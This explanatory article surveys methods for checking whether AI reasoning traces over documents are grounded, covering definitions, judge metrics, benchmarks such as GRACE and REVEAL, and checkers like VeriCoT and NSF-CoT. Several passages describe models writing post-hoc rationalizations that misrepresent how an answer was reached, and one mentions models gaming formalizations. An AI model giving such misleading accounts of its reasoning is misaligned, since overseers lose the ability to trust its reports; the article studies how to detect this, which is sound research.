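# Is chain-of-thought reasoning over long documents grounded in the source, and can LLM judges tell?

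## What it means for a reasoning step to be grounded in a document

Before answering a hard question, a large language model often writes out intermediate steps, which are called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. When the question is about a document, a step is grounded if the document supports it and ungrounded otherwise.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the material into a query, a trace and an answer. The query is everything the model receives, namely the question and any documents that come with it. Those documents are the source. Evaluators differ in how they split the trace into steps. Some split it at every sentence and others at every blank line, so the same passage can count as one step or three.

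"Long context" here means an input of roughly 16,000 tokens or more. That is about 40 pages, based on Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. It also lists several models that accept a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate. People mostly use such models for routine work. In FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's 2024 test of document-based answers, about half of the tasks involve medical or legal documents, and the most common requests are to find a fact or to find and summarize a passage.

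Checking every sentence of a trace against 500 pages by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to a second model, an LLM judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the practice as one language model evaluating another's output, typically against a rubric. It cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that capable models could evaluate text at scale but had systematic biases. FACTS Grounding uses three judges from three different companies.

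### The definition

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, define a grounded step formally. Let *R* = {*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ} be the references, meaning the passages of the source. Let *q* be the question and *S* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) the trace that a model writes when given *R* and *q*. A step *s*ᵢ is grounded if every claim it introduces meets one of two conditions:

- *R* supports the claim directly.
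- The claim follows by valid deduction from *R* alone, for instance by combining facts from two passages or applying a rule that the source lays down.

A step is ungrounded if it contradicts *R* or makes a claim that *R* does not support, including an invented one. Both conditions depend on entailment, the relation in which the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another.

The word "every" makes this a strict test, since one ungrounded claim makes the whole step ungrounded. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the manual for a commercial grounding checker, applies the same rule to sentences. In its example, the checker treats the whole sentence "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" as ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the founders are right.

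Studies differ on what counts as a "valid" inference. The judge instructions in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of tests for LLM judges, also count "reasonable inferences" as grounded, which can go beyond what the text entails. Lee and Hockenmaier define groundedness only as agreement with the explicit information in the query, and they treat a faulty inference from correct premises as a failure of validity, a separate criterion. Pham and colleagues count a step with either kind of error as ungrounded. Two studies can therefore report different rates of ungrounded steps on the same traces even if neither has made a mistake.

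### A worked example

In an invented example, the source has two sentences: "The Alder bridge opened in 1931 and closed for repair from 1978 to 1981. The Birch bridge opened in 1954." The question is how many years apart the bridges opened. A model writes six steps and answers "23 years".

| Step | Text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I will find both opening dates and subtract." | No claim | A plan, with nothing to check |
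| 2 | "The Alder bridge opened in 1931." | Grounded | The source states it |
| 3 | "The Birch bridge opened in 1954." | Grounded | The source states it |
| 4 | "Birch replaced Alder." | Ungrounded | The source does not mention a replacement |
| 5 | "Alder never closed." | Ungrounded | The source gives a closure from 1978 to 1981 |
| 6 | "1954 − 1931 = 23." | Grounded | A valid deduction from the two dates |

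The answer is right, although two of the six steps are ungrounded. Step 6 uses only steps 2 and 3, so the errors in steps 4 and 5 don't affect the answer. Someone who looked only at the answer would not notice these errors.

Step 1 makes no claims, so the score depends on whether it is counted. Under the formal definition it passes automatically, because a step with no claims has no unsupported claims, and the trace scores four out of six. Google Cloud's checker exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found." from checking. Leaving out step 1 in the same way gives three out of five. The gap between the two conventions could be large in a long trace with many plans and remarks.

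*RankJudge* also complicates step 5, because it instructs the judge to skip negative claims unless the source directly contradicts them. The source contradicts "Alder never closed," so the judge should catch that claim. But the judge would skip "Birch never closed," which is ungrounded under the formal definition because the source has no information on whether Birch closed.

The two bad steps also take different amounts of work to check. One passage is enough to refute step 5, but showing that step 4 has no support means ruling out support anywhere in the source. A checker can do that quickly when the source is two sentences long, but would have to read or search all of a 500-page document.

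### Grounded, true and faithful

A step is grounded if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. If the model had added that 1931 fell during the Great Depression, that step would be true but ungrounded, because neither sentence of the source mentions it. Pham and colleagues report a case in which a model, working from passages about Swedish footballers, wrote that Bromma is a district of Stockholm. This is correct, but the passages never mention it, and the annotators marked the step as ungrounded. A step can also be grounded but false, as step 3 would be if the source had a misprint and Birch really opened in 1955.

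It makes sense to mark a true statement as an error when the model was told to reason from the source alone, as it was in that case. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides does not want the usual terms of such contracts, even if the model reproduces them accurately from its training.

The literature also uses "faithfulness" for two different properties. *Context faithfulness* is agreement between the trace and the source, which is what grounding checks measure. *Process faithfulness* is agreement between the trace and the computation that produced the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that research on text generation traditionally used the word to mean support from the input, while research on reasoning usually uses it to mean an accurate account of how the model reached its prediction. Lee and Hockenmaier find that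 context faithfulness is the more common meaning. A headline figure for "faithful" reasoning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property was measured.

A reasoning step can have either property without the other. The table below includes stipulated facts about what happened inside the model, which a reader of a trace could not simply look up. "Memory" means what the model retains from training.

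| | The step matches the computation | The step does not match the computation |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Birch opened in 1954." The model took the date from the source and subtracted from it. | "Birch opened in 1954." The model had the answer 23 from memory and added the date afterwards. |
| **Ungrounded** | "Birch replaced Alder, so its date is the later one." The model invented the replacement and did use it to order the subtraction. | "Alder never closed, so its date is reliable." The source contradicts this, and the model made no use of it. |

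The sentence in the top row is the same in both cells. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make this point about citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model drew the answer from that document or already had the answer and found a document to match. A judge that sees only the source, the question and the trace can compare the step with the source, but it has no direct evidence of how the model produced the step.

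Researchers have tried to assess process faithfulness anyway. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, treat it as a yes-or-no question of whether a single trace reflects the model's internal reasoning. They accept that nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so their annotators look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps. One of the two causes of unfaithfulness they describe is post-hoc reasoning, in which the model constructs its steps to justify an answer it already has.

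Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose an intervention instead. If the answer depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer. For example, one could edit step 3 to read 1964 and let the model continue. An answer of 33 would suggest that the model was using the step. An answer of 23 is harder to interpret when the source is still in the input, since the model might have corrected the date from the original sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how models explain their outputs, describes all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and warns that their results can vary across tasks and models.

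### How to score a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with labels they trust, usually from people. Suppose people label 100 steps, 20 as ungrounded and 80 as grounded. The judge flags 16 of the 20 ungrounded steps and 8 of the 80 grounded ones.

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of ungrounded steps that the judge flags: 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- The false alarm rate is the share of grounded steps that it wrongly flags: 8 of 80, or 0.10.
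- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 0.67.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision: 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67), or 0.73.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ungrounded steps flagged and the share of grounded steps passed: (0.80 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.85, where 0.5 is chance.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge and the people agree on 88 steps, chance alone would give about 66, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65.

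Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is a poor measure of a judge when most steps are grounded. In this example, a judge that labeled every step grounded would be 80% accurate but would catch no ungrounded steps, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

F1 has subtler problems because it depends on how common ungrounded steps are and on which label counts as the target. If the same judge, with the same detection and false alarm rates, checks 1,000 steps of which only 50 are ungrounded, it flags 40 steps correctly and 95 wrongly. Precision falls to 0.30 and F1 to 0.43, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. In the original 100 steps, the judge's F1 is 0.73 for finding ungrounded steps and 0.92 for finding grounded ones.

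The choice of measure can change which judge ranks higher. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. The first judge had a detection rate of 0.76 and a false alarm rate of 0.15, and the second had 0.57 and 0.08. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. Collot and colleagues prefer the first because they want to compare how often models misbehave, and the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's detection and false alarm rates. This is a good argument for that purpose, but someone who has to follow up every flag by hand might still prefer the second judge, whose precision was 0.41 against 0.32.

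Kappa needs the most careful interpretation because, as Collot and colleagues point out, it measures whether labellers are consistent with each other, not whether their labels are right. The two annotators employed by Shen and colleagues labelled process faithfulness, which neither of them could observe, and still agreed closely, with a final kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject area.

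### Where the views part

Checking six steps takes more work than checking one answer, but Nwadike and colleagues argue that it adds something. A model can reach the same correct answer by memorization, by loose association or by working the problem through, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone. How much errors in the steps matter depends largely on how people use the trace. The errors in steps 4 and 5 of the bridge trace don't affect someone who only wants the number 23, but a historian who copies the trace into an account of the two bridges would publish both errors.

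Nwadike and colleagues prefer to check steps mechanically, for example by verifying arithmetic, and treat judging by rubric as a fallback that yields weaker evidence. But checking reasoning about documents mostly has to rely on a judge, since a calculator can confirm step 6 but not step 4. The judge's task is narrower than the first model's, because it is given a specific claim to compare with the source. It is an empirical question whether this advantage holds when the source is several hundred pages long, or despite the biases that Zheng and colleagues found.

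A fully grounded trace gives the reader at least a route from the source to the answer that she can check, and for many purposes that is enough. But the trace may be a rationalization, written to fit an answer that came from somewhere else. Nwadike and colleagues accept that this happens, and reply that process faithfulness is something for researchers to measure and improve, and that traces are worth evaluating in the meantime. That is a reasonable position for a research programme, but it is less helpful to someone who takes a grounded trace as evidence that the model will rely on the source in future cases where the document and the model's memory disagree.

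## How a reasoning trace is checked against its source

Most checkers work in five stages. They split the trace into steps or single claims, set aside steps that make no claim, find the passages relevant to each remaining claim, decide whether those passages support it, contradict it or do neither, and combine the verdicts into a result for the whole trace. Some checkers merge stages. For example, a judge with the entire source in its prompt finds the relevant passages and reaches a verdict together. Mistakes can occur at every stage, and the final score doesn't show where they occurred.

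### From trace to verdict

Checkers usually split a trace into sentences, but one sentence can hold several claims. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), a Microsoft Research method for checking text that a model writes from long documents, rewrites the text as self-contained claims and then breaks each claim into parts. The paper's example is a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of a move into healthcare. A source could confirm both purchases without giving the motive. VeriTrail uses the parts to guide its search and then gives one verdict on the whole claim. The claim passes only if every part has support.

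Splitting also removes context. Suppose the bridge trace had read "Alder is the older bridge. It opened in 1954." The second sentence is wrong, since Alder opened in 1931. But a checker that sees only that sentence may accept it, because the source mentions a bridge that opened in 1954 and nothing in the sentence shows that "It" means Alder. Missing context can also make a true step look unsupported. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, used a model to replace pronouns with names before searching for evidence. One true step was still marked unsupported, because it said only "Brown" and the search returned nothing relevant to the basketball player Jaylen Brown.

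A checker can also fail a plan such as step 1, rather than pass it automatically or leave it out of the count. The judge prompt in *FaithRL* (2026), a method for training models to reason faithfully, assigns 0 to a segment that is a plan or a restatement, or that adds no new information. Under this rule, the bridge trace scores three out of six. The rule makes some sense in training, where rewarding empty steps would probably teach the model to write more of them. But read literally, it could also fail step 2, which only repeats the source.

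The search for passages can fail unnoticed. Jacovi and colleagues retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs for each factual step and found 38.6% of the steps unsupported. They examined 40 of these by hand and found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For 13 of the true ones, the paragraphs were relevant but a reader also needed background knowledge, such as what "ACM" stands for. They estimate that imperfect retrieval explains roughly half of the unsupported steps, but by their own counts the search had clearly returned the wrong paragraphs in only seven of the 40 cases.

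VeriTrail partly guards against bad searches. It numbers every sentence of the material, asks a model for the numbers of the relevant ones, and discards any number that matches no sentence, so the model cannot invent a quotation. If the model selects nothing, the claim counts as not fully supported, so a missed passage causes a false alarm. After a negative verdict, VeriTrail therefore searches the material behind every text it has just read, including texts in which it found nothing.

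The checker also has to consider the passages together. Step 6, "1954 − 1931 = 23," needs both sentences of the source, so a checker that compared it with one sentence at a time would never find support. If the source had a separate sentence, "It closed for repair from 1978 to 1981," a search for "Alder" might miss it, and the checker would then label step 5 ("Alder never closed") unsupported when the source contradicts it. VeriTrail addresses this by giving the verdict step the full passage, not just the selected sentence. Giving the judge the whole source removes the need for a search, but the judge may overlook the relevant passage.

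Checkers use different standards for support. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. Metropolitansky and Larson require the source to "strongly imply" the whole claim, and have a separate verdict for ambiguous or conflicting sources. Checkers also need a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. If the bridge trace continued with "So Alder is no longer in use," that step would follow reasonably well from the invented replacement in step 4. It would be ungrounded under the formal definition, which allows deductions only from the source, but a checker that only compares each step with earlier steps might accept it.

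How verdicts are combined can matter more than any single verdict. If every step with a claim must pass, the bridge trace fails because of steps 4 and 5. If only the steps the answer depends on count, it passes, because steps 2, 3 and 6 are all grounded. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, measured the difference on a small reasoning model answering questions about news articles. Its answers were faithful to the article 67% of the time, but only 6% of its traces had no unfaithful sentence. Some of the flagged sentences were transitions or asides. When Nie and colleagues counted only the sentences most relevant to the answer, identified by an ablation test, the share of traces with no unfaithful sentence rose to 39%.

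A strict rule also compounds the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it will pass all 30 sentences of a flawless trace only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). A very low share of clean traces, like the 6% above, may therefore partly reflect the judge's errors, especially if the traces are long.

### REVEAL and its successors

Researchers need reasoning steps with trusted labels to measure how well a checker works. Jacovi and colleagues built an early set, REVEAL, whose main part has 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three language models. Annotators marked whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They checked facts for attribution, meaning support from a retrieved paragraph. For inferences, they checked whether the step followed from the earlier ones, assuming any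 stated facts were true.

One of their examples shows why it is useful to check facts separately from inferences. A trace gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong but the inference is correct, so someone fixing the trace needs to look up a number and would waste time looking for a flaw in the logic.

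About 77% of the models' answers had a step that the evidence did not fully support, while 18.5% had a logical error. Checkers found logical errors harder to judge than factual support. They did better when they judged each step and combined the results than when they gave a single verdict on the whole answer. With Google's PaLM 2, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) rose from 61.9 to 76.4, and with GPT-3 from 35.6 to 71.9.

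REVEAL has two limitations as evidence about grounding in a document. The models wrote their answers without the evidence paragraphs, which the researchers retrieved afterwards, so an unsupported step does not show a model departing from a source it was given. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement among the five annotators was only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the answers to a separate set because fewer than three annotators agreed on some step.

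Later work built on different parts of this design. In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025) built a dataset of deductive steps manually labeled for soundness and found that language models detect unsound steps fairly well. The closest successor for documents is GRACE, the benchmark by Pham and colleagues that supplied the formal definition of a grounded step. The models in GRACE had the passages in their prompt while reasoning, so a departure from the passages is a real failure of grounding. Pham and colleagues also replaced the separate labels for attribution and logic with a single verdict and an error category.

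The human-labelled part of GRACE has 2,044 steps from ten models, and agreement on whether a step was faithful reached a kappa of 0.82. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three LLM judges had disagreed. This makes the benchmark difficult, so scores on it probably understate how well a judge would do on ordinary traces.

### Kinds of checker

The most flexible checker is a prompted LLM judge. In GRACE, the judge receives the source, the question, the trace and a list of error types. Including the list improves detection. The judge labels every step and gives a category and a short explanation for each bad one. Pham and colleagues also tried giving the judge one step at a time, along with the steps before it. This lowered F1 from 77.5 to 67.3 for Gemma-4-31B but raised it from 74.6 to 75.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The better setup seems to depend on the model, so a developer would have to test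 both.

Developers can also have several judges vote. Three judges labelled the full pool of GRACE traces, and all three agreed on 79.2% of steps. But two of them were Qwen3.5 models, and models from one family are likely to share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

A second kind of checker is a small entailment model, trained to estimate whether a passage entails a claim. It needs little enough compute to run on every sentence. On REVEAL, an 11-billion-parameter model of this kind had the best macro-F1 for deciding whether a paragraph supported a step, at 88.4 against 85.9 for PaLM 2. It did much worse than PaLM 2 when the checker also had to separate contradiction from missing evidence (55.0 against 70.7) and on logical steps (47.3 against 77.6).

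Small checkers have improved since then. Si and colleagues report that FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 sets of document-checking tasks, including one from REVEAL. FaithLens also explains its verdicts. Its training rewards explanations that help a weaker model reach the right label, so they should be informative, but that reward doesn't require them to describe accurately how FaithLens reached its verdict. Like other models of this type, FaithLens checks a claim against a document, and a step such as "So the first one is older" has no definite meaning until someone fills in the names.

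The third kind combines a language model with a logic solver, a program that determines whether one formula follows from others. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, work through a trace as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. The solver tests the formula against the statements accepted so far. If they contradict it, the step is a contradiction, and if they entail it, the step passes.
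3. If they do neither, the language model proposes extra premises from the source or from common sense, and the solver tests whether the step now follows. If it doesn't, the step is ungrounded.
4. An LLM judge can check whether the source really contains the premises attributed to it.

In the bridge trace, the two opening dates are premises taken from the source, and step 6 follows by arithmetic. Step 4 becomes something like *replaced(Birch, Alder)*, which is ungrounded because no premise from the source supports it. The solver can only compare formulas it has been given, so step 5 counts as a contradiction only if the language model includes the 1978 closure as a premise. Otherwise step 5 is ungrounded too.

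The solver makes VeriCoT strict. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces, 45.2% passed on a set of small artificial rule systems, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. Feng and colleagues use "precision" for the share of passing traces with a correct answer, not the share of flags that are right, and report 94.1%, 84.3% and 87.0%. Among all traces, 75.8%, 81.4% and 80.0% had correct answers, so a pass is quite informative for the rule systems and only slightly so for the biomedical questions. A failure is weak evidence of a wrong answer, since about 79% of the traces that failed in tax law still had the right one.

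VeriCoT also accepts common-sense premises that the source doesn't contain, so it doesn't strictly test grounding. More fundamentally, the solver checks the formula and not the English sentence, so a bad translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes a test for this on 303 logic problems. A model tries to prove that a conclusion is true and, in a separate run, that it is false. If both attempts succeed, at least one translation must have misstated the problem. The test can't detect an error that both translations share.

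### NSF-CoT

The checkers so far compare a step with the source but don't examine how the model produced it. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) try to do both in *NSF-CoT*. Their method first translates the facts in the context and each step of the trace into simple logical statements.

It then uses counterfactual attribution to estimate which facts the model relied on when writing each step. Such methods remove or alter a fact and measure how the model's output changes. If deleting the sentence about Birch made the model much less likely to write "Birch opened in 1954," the model was probably using that sentence. If the deletion made no difference, the date may have come from memory.

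Finally, a hybrid checker verifies each step. It combines an LLM judge of entailment with an SMT solver, a type of logic solver that can also handle arithmetic. The two have complementary strengths, since a solver can confirm a subtraction, while a judge can recognize that "opened to traffic in 1954" supports "opened in 1954." Each step gets three scores, which NSF-CoT combines into an overall faithfulness score:

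- Groundedness is high if the full context supports the step.
- Validity is high if the facts that the model relied on support the step.
- Utility is high if the step helps to reach the final answer.

The names resemble the criteria in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, but "validity" means something different here. Lee and Hockenmaier call a step invalid when its inference is faulty. In NSF-CoT, a step can be a good inference from the source and still have low validity if the model didn't use the part of the source that supports it. If the model remembered Birch's opening date from training, step 3 would score high on groundedness and low on validity, but an ordinary judge would miss that the model hadn't used the source. The difference between the two scores is arguably more useful than the combined score, which could be low for several unrelated reasons.

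Pramanik and colleagues tested NSF-CoT on OpenBookQA and QASC, which contain school science questions, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioral monitoring, and it identified unfaithful steps that harmed the model's final decision. These results are encouraging evidence for measuring support and reliance together, but they don't show that NSF-CoT finds more ungrounded steps than a good LLM judge would, because the three alternatives mainly look for signs of how the model reached its answer.

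All three datasets also have short contexts. For a document with 10,000 facts and a trace of 30 steps, testing each fact separately for each step would take 300,000 tests, although testing facts in groups would reduce this. Long documents also contain repeated facts. If a contract gives the same date in four places, deleting one of them may have no effect even if the model took the date from there.

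### The redaction audit

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, also remove evidence, but from the verifier's input. The reasoning model writes each step as a claim with the passages it cites and, optionally, a stated confidence. A separate verifier model labels the claim as entailed, contradicted, not in the context or unverifiable. The audit then replaces the text of the cited passages with a redaction marker and runs the verifier again.

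Let *o* be the stated confidence, *p*₁ the verifier's probability that the full source entails the step, and *p*₀ its probability after the redaction. The audit measures the distance between two probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are equal:

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

It then compares two quantities:

- Required bits = *D*(*o*, *p*₀), the evidence needed to justify the stated confidence.
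- Observed bits = *D*(*p*₁, *p*₀), the evidence that the cited passages supplied.

Suppose a step has a stated confidence of 0.95, and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.5 with the passage hidden. That confidence requires 0.95 log₂(1.9) + 0.05 log₂(0.1), or about 0.71 bits. If the probability rises to only 0.7 when the verifier can read the passage, the passage supplies 0.7 log₂(1.4) + 0.3 log₂(0.6), or about 0.12 bits. The audit flags the step because this is too little evidence for the stated confidence.

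*D*(*a*, *p*₀) grows as *a* moves away from *p*₀, so if *o* and *p*₁ are both above *p*₀, the step passes exactly when *p*₁ is at least as high as *o*, whatever the value of *p*₀. A step with a stated confidence of 0.95 would pass if the verifier's probability was 0.94 with the passage hidden and 0.96 with it shown, even though hiding the passage made almost no difference. The formulas also don't distinguish a rise in probability from a fall. If reading the passage lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the same step would still pass, because the observed 0.74 bits exceed the required 0.02. Anyone using the audit should therefore look at *p*₀ and *p*₁ as well as the verdict.

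Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 0.75 in their experiments. On an artificial task, Mistral-7B had to recall a value after 2,048 tokens of filler. Its answers were right in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of those flagged. The separation was weaker on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was right in 83.3% of passing traces and 61.5% of flagged ones. The audit flagged almost four out of five traces there, and most of the flagged traces had correct answers. The verifier's average probability with no evidence was about 0.04, far below the target. For most steps, the test therefore probably depended only on whether the verifier's probability with the full text reached 0.75, which can be checked without hiding any of the text.

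In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues apply a related idea to the links between steps. They make controlled changes to a trace to separate real dependence of one step on another from a model's tendency to endorse reasoning that merely sounds coherent.

Even a large drop in the verifier's confidence is evidence about the verifier. If its probability for "Birch opened in 1954" falls from 0.98 to 0.05 when the Birch sentence is removed, the verifier needed that sentence to confirm the date. The model that wrote the trace might still have taken the date from memory, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't rule this out. Testing whether that model relied on the sentence would require hiding the sentence from it and checking whether it still wrote the same step.

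## The case for checking every step and not only the answer

The main argument for checking every step is that an answer check passes any trace that ends in the right answer, whatever its steps contain. Pham and colleagues argue that accuracy figures therefore overstate how well models reason. *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of LLM judges, counts a chain of reasoning as unfaithful if one step is inconsistent with its context, even if the final answer is correct.

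The logic of checking every step is hard to dispute. Whether it is worth the extra work depends on how often correct answers come with ungrounded steps, how much harm those steps do when the answer is correct, and how well judges can find them.

### The GRACE benchmark

Pham and colleagues took the questions for GRACE from four existing datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from American graduate admissions tests and Chinese civil service exams, respectively. Many logic questions are about facts outside the passage, such as what would weaken its argument if true. Pham and colleagues removed these questions, 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA, because grounding has no clear meaning for them.

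Ten models then answered the questions. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All ten had instructions to use only the supplied passages and to cite the ones they used. They wrote 160,000 traces, with more than 640,000 steps in total.

Pham and colleagues derived their error types from a model's descriptions of bad steps instead of choosing a list in advance. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, flagged more than 30,000 steps in a large sample of traces and described in its own words what was wrong with each. A clustering algorithm sorted most of the descriptions by meaning into 138 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into eight categories. This worked better for factual errors than for logical ones. The model tended to describe logical errors only by stating that the conclusion didn't follow,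 so those descriptions ended up in one group of about 10,700. Pham and colleagues had to rerun the process on the logic questions, with a prompt about the structure of each inference, to get four logical categories.

| Questions | Category | Example from GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Groundedness violation | No passage says where the director Mario Bava died. The step infers Rome, partly because the film was Italian. |
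| Multi-hop | Contradiction | The passage says the French won at Borodino. The step says the Russians did. |
| Multi-hop | Confusion | The step gives Finland the Dutch name for a type of college. |
| Multi-hop | Evidence neglect | The step says the passages don't mention when the Circus Maximus was built. One does. |
| Logic | Reversed reasoning | The passage says a group must be united to have influence. The step says an inability to unite is necessary. |
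| Logic | Wrong argument reading | The passage describes an alliance against Napoleon. The step makes him a member. |
| Logic | Rule violation | The passage rules out Canada for Berto. The step sends him there. |
| Logic | Overreaching claim | "Almost all advances" becomes "every advance". |

Pham and colleagues found the same eight categories when they repeated the process with Gemma-4-31B, although people did the final merging both times. The boundaries between the logical categories are less stable, since reversed reasoning made up 25.7% of logical errors in Qwen's critiques but 13.3% in Gemma's.

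The three LLM judges, two Qwen3.5 models and one Gemma 4 model, used this list to label all 160,000 traces. The traces they largely agreed on became training data, and 437 of those they disagreed on became the human-labelled test set. Four annotators worked in pairs, with both members of a pair labelling every step and a fifth person settling their disagreements. The annotators agreed almost as well on the type of error (a kappa of 0.75) as on whether a step was grounded (0.82).

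### Right answers with ungrounded steps

Of the test traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so checking only the answer would have passed them. Ungrounded steps made up 49.0% of all steps in 2WikiMHQA and 44.0% in MuSiQue, compared with 30.8% in ReClor and 29.4% in LogiQA. Pham and colleagues suggest that the multi-hop questions in the first two datasets have a higher share of ungrounded steps because each link between passages is another chance to make a mistake.

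Ungrounded steps are probably rarer in ordinary traces than in this test set, because a trace that all three judges considered flawless was unlikely to be included. The 49.5% may also be too high for ordinary traces, since judges presumably disagree most about subtle errors, which seem less likely than blatant ones to spoil an answer. That figure is the share of flawed traces that end in a right answer, and the share of right answers that have a flawed trace behind them could be much lower.

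The rate of ungrounded steps also depends on the model, ranging from 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The three open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8%, compared with 43.7% for the five smaller ones. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of the ten tested and would probably do better.

Ungrounded steps seem to predict wrong answers to some extent. On logic questions, 47.3% of the flawed traces reached the right answer, while the average answer score across all test traces was 69 to 71 out of 100. On multi-hop questions, the figures were 51.6% and 60 to 62. The comparison is rough because the answer score can give partial credit. But if it holds, checking the steps also gives some evidence about whether the answer is right. That would help someone asking about a real contract, who has no answer key and often no other way to check the answer.

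Pham and colleagues describe two ways a flawed trace can reach a correct answer. In the Bromma example above, the model added a fact from memory. They treat this as a shortcut around the source, but the case is less clear because one of the passages calls another club the Bromma club's "Stockholm rival", so a reader could place the club in Stockholm without the added fact.

A model can also reach the right answer after an ungrounded step by correcting itself. Under the rule in one logic question, a seller commits fraud by calling an item sound while knowing it is defective. Wilton sells a bicycle with bad brakes, knows very little about its condition, and says it works well. In its first step, the model matches this to the definition of fraud. In its second, it takes into account that Wilton didn't know about the brakes. It then picks the right option, but the first step still counts as ungrounded.

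### How much the errors matter

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied how such errors affect the argument. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 hard physics questions. There was no source document, so physicists and LLMs looked for false steps rather than unsupported ones. They labelled the first false step in each trace, and the lead author settled disagreements.

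Of the 237 traces, 154 had the right answer, and 24 of those contained an error. In eight, the error was in an idea that the model repaired or abandoned. In seven it was in a side claim, and in another seven it was a slip in the working that didn't change the answer. Only two traces depended on a faulty argument. In one of them, a question about a violin mute, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency moves up or down. It said "down" because an amplitude decreases, but the frequency goes down for a different reason.

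This seriously challenges the case for checking every step. If GRACE's errors divide in the same way, most of the right answers in the 49.5% had adequate support despite the bad step. The Bromma and bicycle traces both look fairly harmless in this sense.

Documents could be a harder case than physics, though. In the news-article study by Nie and colleagues, 67% of answers were faithful, but only 39% of traces had no unfaithful sentence that mattered to the answer, so at least 28% of traces combined a faithful answer with such a sentence. In physics the figure was under 1% (two of 237). The news study used a small model, and false alarms probably account for part of the 28%, but it would take a lot of them to close the gap. Sorting GRACE's flawed traces by whether the answer depended on the error would help test this.

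### How well judges find the bad steps

Pham and colleagues scored each judge on detecting ungrounded steps and on naming the type of error.

| Judge | Detection (F1) | Naming the error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

Ungrounded steps are so common in the test set that a judge flagging every step would score an F1 of about 55, if "ungrounded" is the target label, as it probably is. Without special training, Qwen3-8B scores below that baseline. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores well above it but is still far from perfect.

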